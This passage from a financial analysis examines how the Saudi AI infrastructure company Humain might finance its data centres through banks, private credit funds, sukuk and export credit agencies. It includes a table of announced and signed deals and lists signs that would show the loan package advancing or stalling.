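Foreign banks can offer Humain the dollars it needs to buy American chips, and experience of lending against chips. JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ arranged CoreWeave's $2.6 billion chip loan in August 2026, Global Data Center Hub reported. Banks usually take modest shares of such loans. Stanciuc described a $900 million credit facility for the data centre company Nscale, in which 12 banks put in an average of $75 million, less than a quarter of the average in the financial district's loan. At $75 million each, Humain would need 71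 banks to raise $5.33 billion.

Both of those deals closed before AI shares fell. On 5 November technology stocks had their worst day in a year, as investors worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

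A fall in share prices can affect a lender even if tenants keep paying rent. Startups such as Together AI find it harder to raise money and so become riskier tenants. Humain's SpaceX shares may be worth less if it needs to sell them. Banks that had planned to sell part of a loan to other investors may be left holding all of it, and will then lend less next time.

In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. The Bank supervises HSBC and Standard Chartered, two of the foreign banks most active in the Gulf, so their credit committees will expect questions about new AI lending.

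Humain's deals with xAI and Together AI, its two largest announced customers, are open to the charge of being circular because Saudi money has gone into both companies. A foreign bank could still lend against a contract with AWS, which has no such connection. Before lending against the other two contracts, it would probably ask for proof that xAI and Together AI could pay without Saudi money.

The Bank also expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Humain's package is less than 2% of that, so the market is large enough for it. But a lender who wants to invest in AI can buy the debt of Amazon or Microsoft instead, so Humain would have to pay noticeably more.

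Infra signed its loans three days after the worst day for technology stocks. The timing is reassuring about the state's commitment, but it is little evidence of how foreign banks will act, since they have no duty to develop the Saudi economy and can wait for the market to settle.

### Private credit funds

Private credit funds lend money raised from pension funds, insurers and other investors. They can accept risks that a bank would reject, such as a building that is unfinished or only partly let, and charge more in return. Alvarez & Marsal recommends negotiating with banks and private funds at the same time, and estimates that the competition can lower the interest rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. On 20 billion riyals, that would save Humain 100 million to 200 million riyals in the first year. The firm earns fees for running such negotiations. The saving would be smaller if only one or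 two funds were willing to lend in Riyadh.

Private funds may be more flexible than banks, but two recent deals relied heavily on a large company's credit. Eagle Point, an American investment firm, is lending about $1.3 billion towards a Texas data centre for Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*). The loan is about 8% of a $16 billion package in which Google is backing the senior debt, which is repaid first. Firmus, the Australian company that borrowed from funds led by Blackstone, can draw its money only against contracts with strong customers.

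Humain could borrow from a fund at a high rate to construct one building, then replace that loan with cheaper bank debt once a tenant was paying rent. This would be useful if Humain needed to start building before signing a customer. But if no tenant came, it would be left with its most expensive debt on its weakest site.

Goldman Sachs knows most of these funds and was also approaching them for Nvidia. In August 2026 it was talking to potential investors about Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Mobilizes Investors for Nvidia's $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Push* (2026). The bank could introduce Humain in those conversations. But a fund with a fixed amount to invest in AI might choose the Nvidia deals, which are nearly a hundred times as large in total and may include protection provided by Nvidia.

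### Bonds, sukuk and export credit

Bonds and sukuk would suit Humain better in a few years. Investors usually want a credit rating, published accounts and some history of rental income. Alvarez & Marsal says sukuk work well for leased buildings with contracted income and can reach Saudi insurers, pension funds and wealthy families as well as banks. Humain could use them to repay its construction loans once the first data centres were full.

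Most of these securities repay the whole principal at the end. If Humain sold $1 billion of seven-year sukuk, it would pay investors a periodic return for seven years and then owe the full $1 billion at once. It would normally sell new sukuk to repay the old ones, which works only if investors will buy the new ones. A data centre whose main lease ends in year eight would be hard to refinance in year seven.

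PIF or Aramco could issue bonds more easily than Humain and lend it the proceeds. Investors know both well, so they would pay a much lower interest rate. But the debt would be theirs, and PIF wants its companies to raise their own money.

Export credit agencies are government bodies that lend to foreign buyers of their country's goods, or guarantee bank loans to those buyers. A guarantee can persuade a bank to lend for longer or in a riskier country. Under rules agreed by the main exporting countries, the agencies normally cover up to 85% of an export contract, so the buyer has to raise the rest of the money elsewhere.

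The most valuable export credit agency for Humain would be the Export-Import Bank of the United States, since most of Humain's spending is on American chips. But the bank looks at how much of a product's value is American, and manufacturers in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. European, Japanese or Korean agencies could support generators, transformers and cooling equipment from their own countries. These cost far less than chips but last much longer, and agencies are used to financing them. MIS is a Saudi company, so its work would not qualify as an export. No agency has publicly offered Humain support.

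### What Humain has announced and what it has signed

The table lists Humain's financing announcements in date order, with the stage each had reached by early December 2026.

| Date | Amount | Source of the money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 billion venture fund | Not disclosed | Planned; Humain said it could launch by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | About $3 billion at first | AirTrunk and Humain | Partnership announced; no site or firm sum |
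| October 2025 | Not given | Share listing | Planned by 2029; Humain began hiring for it in September 2026 |
| 22 January 2026 | Up to $1.2 billion | Infra | Non-binding framework, partly turned into the November loans |
| 19 May 2026 | At least $5.33 billion | No lender named | Goldman Sachs appointed as adviser, according to Reuters |
| September 2026 | $2.5 billion at first | Investors in a BSF Capital fund | Planned; no regulatory approval announced |
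| 1 November 2026 | $2.6 billion in cash | Aramco | Share purchase closed; cash due during 2026 |
| 8 November 2026 | Up to $293 million | Infra, for chips | Loan signed; amount drawn undisclosed |
| 8 November 2026 | Up to $373 million | Infra, for power | Loan signed; amount drawn undisclosed |

Adding up the column would overstate what Humain might raise, because the November loans came out of the January framework, the BSF Capital fund may include borrowed money also counted in the Goldman package, and the venture fund is for buying stakes in other companies. The only firm commitments are Aramco's cash and the two Infra loans, which total about $3.3 billion.

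The Infra loans could be the first part of the Goldman package, but no public source links the two. Infra agreed its framework four months before Reuters reported that Humain had "recently" hired Goldman. If the loans are part of the package, Humain still has at least 17.5 billion riyals to raise.

By early December 2026, no signing of the Goldman-advised package had been reported, and no arranger, lender or term sheet had become public. Hancock's September account of Humain's fundraising covered the listing and both funds but not this package. The lack of news is not yet a bad sign, because Infra and Humain needed nine and a half months to get from a framework to two fairly small loans, even with the state on both sides. If the larger package took as long from the Reuters report, Humain would sign in early March 2027.

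### Signs that the package is advancing or stalling

The best early sign would be the naming of banks to arrange the loan, which would show that Humain had moved from taking advice to raising money. A new project company for Al Sa'ad or the MIS buildings would suggest that lenders had agreed on a structure. A take-or-pay contract with AWS or another strong customer would matter more than either, because it would make almost every kind of lender easier to persuade.

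Other signs will come from the construction sites. MEED reported in October that Humain was inviting bids for 100 MW at Al Sa'ad. If Humain awards that contract soon after signing a loan, the award and the loan are probably connected. If it awards the contract without a loan, it is probably using Aramco's cash and expects to borrow later. Repeated extensions of the bidding deadline would suggest it does not have the money. Lenders will also watch whether MIS hands over its first building around March 2027 and whether Humain draws on the power loan. Humain has little reason to draw on that loan unless it expects to fill more buildings.

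More state money would be harder to interpret. Another Infra loan, this time alongside commercial banks, would follow the pattern of the Alfanar data centres and help the package. A larger Infra loan without banks, or another cash injection from PIF or Aramco, would keep construction going but suggest that outside lenders had declined or asked for too much. A smaller package, a change of adviser or a switch from project finance to a loan guaranteed by PIF would suggest the same.

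Lenders would learn very little from another framework agreement or a higher target for 2030. They would learn just as little from a headline saying that Humain has "secured" the 20 billion riyals, unless the article names the borrower and the banks and gives the date they signed.
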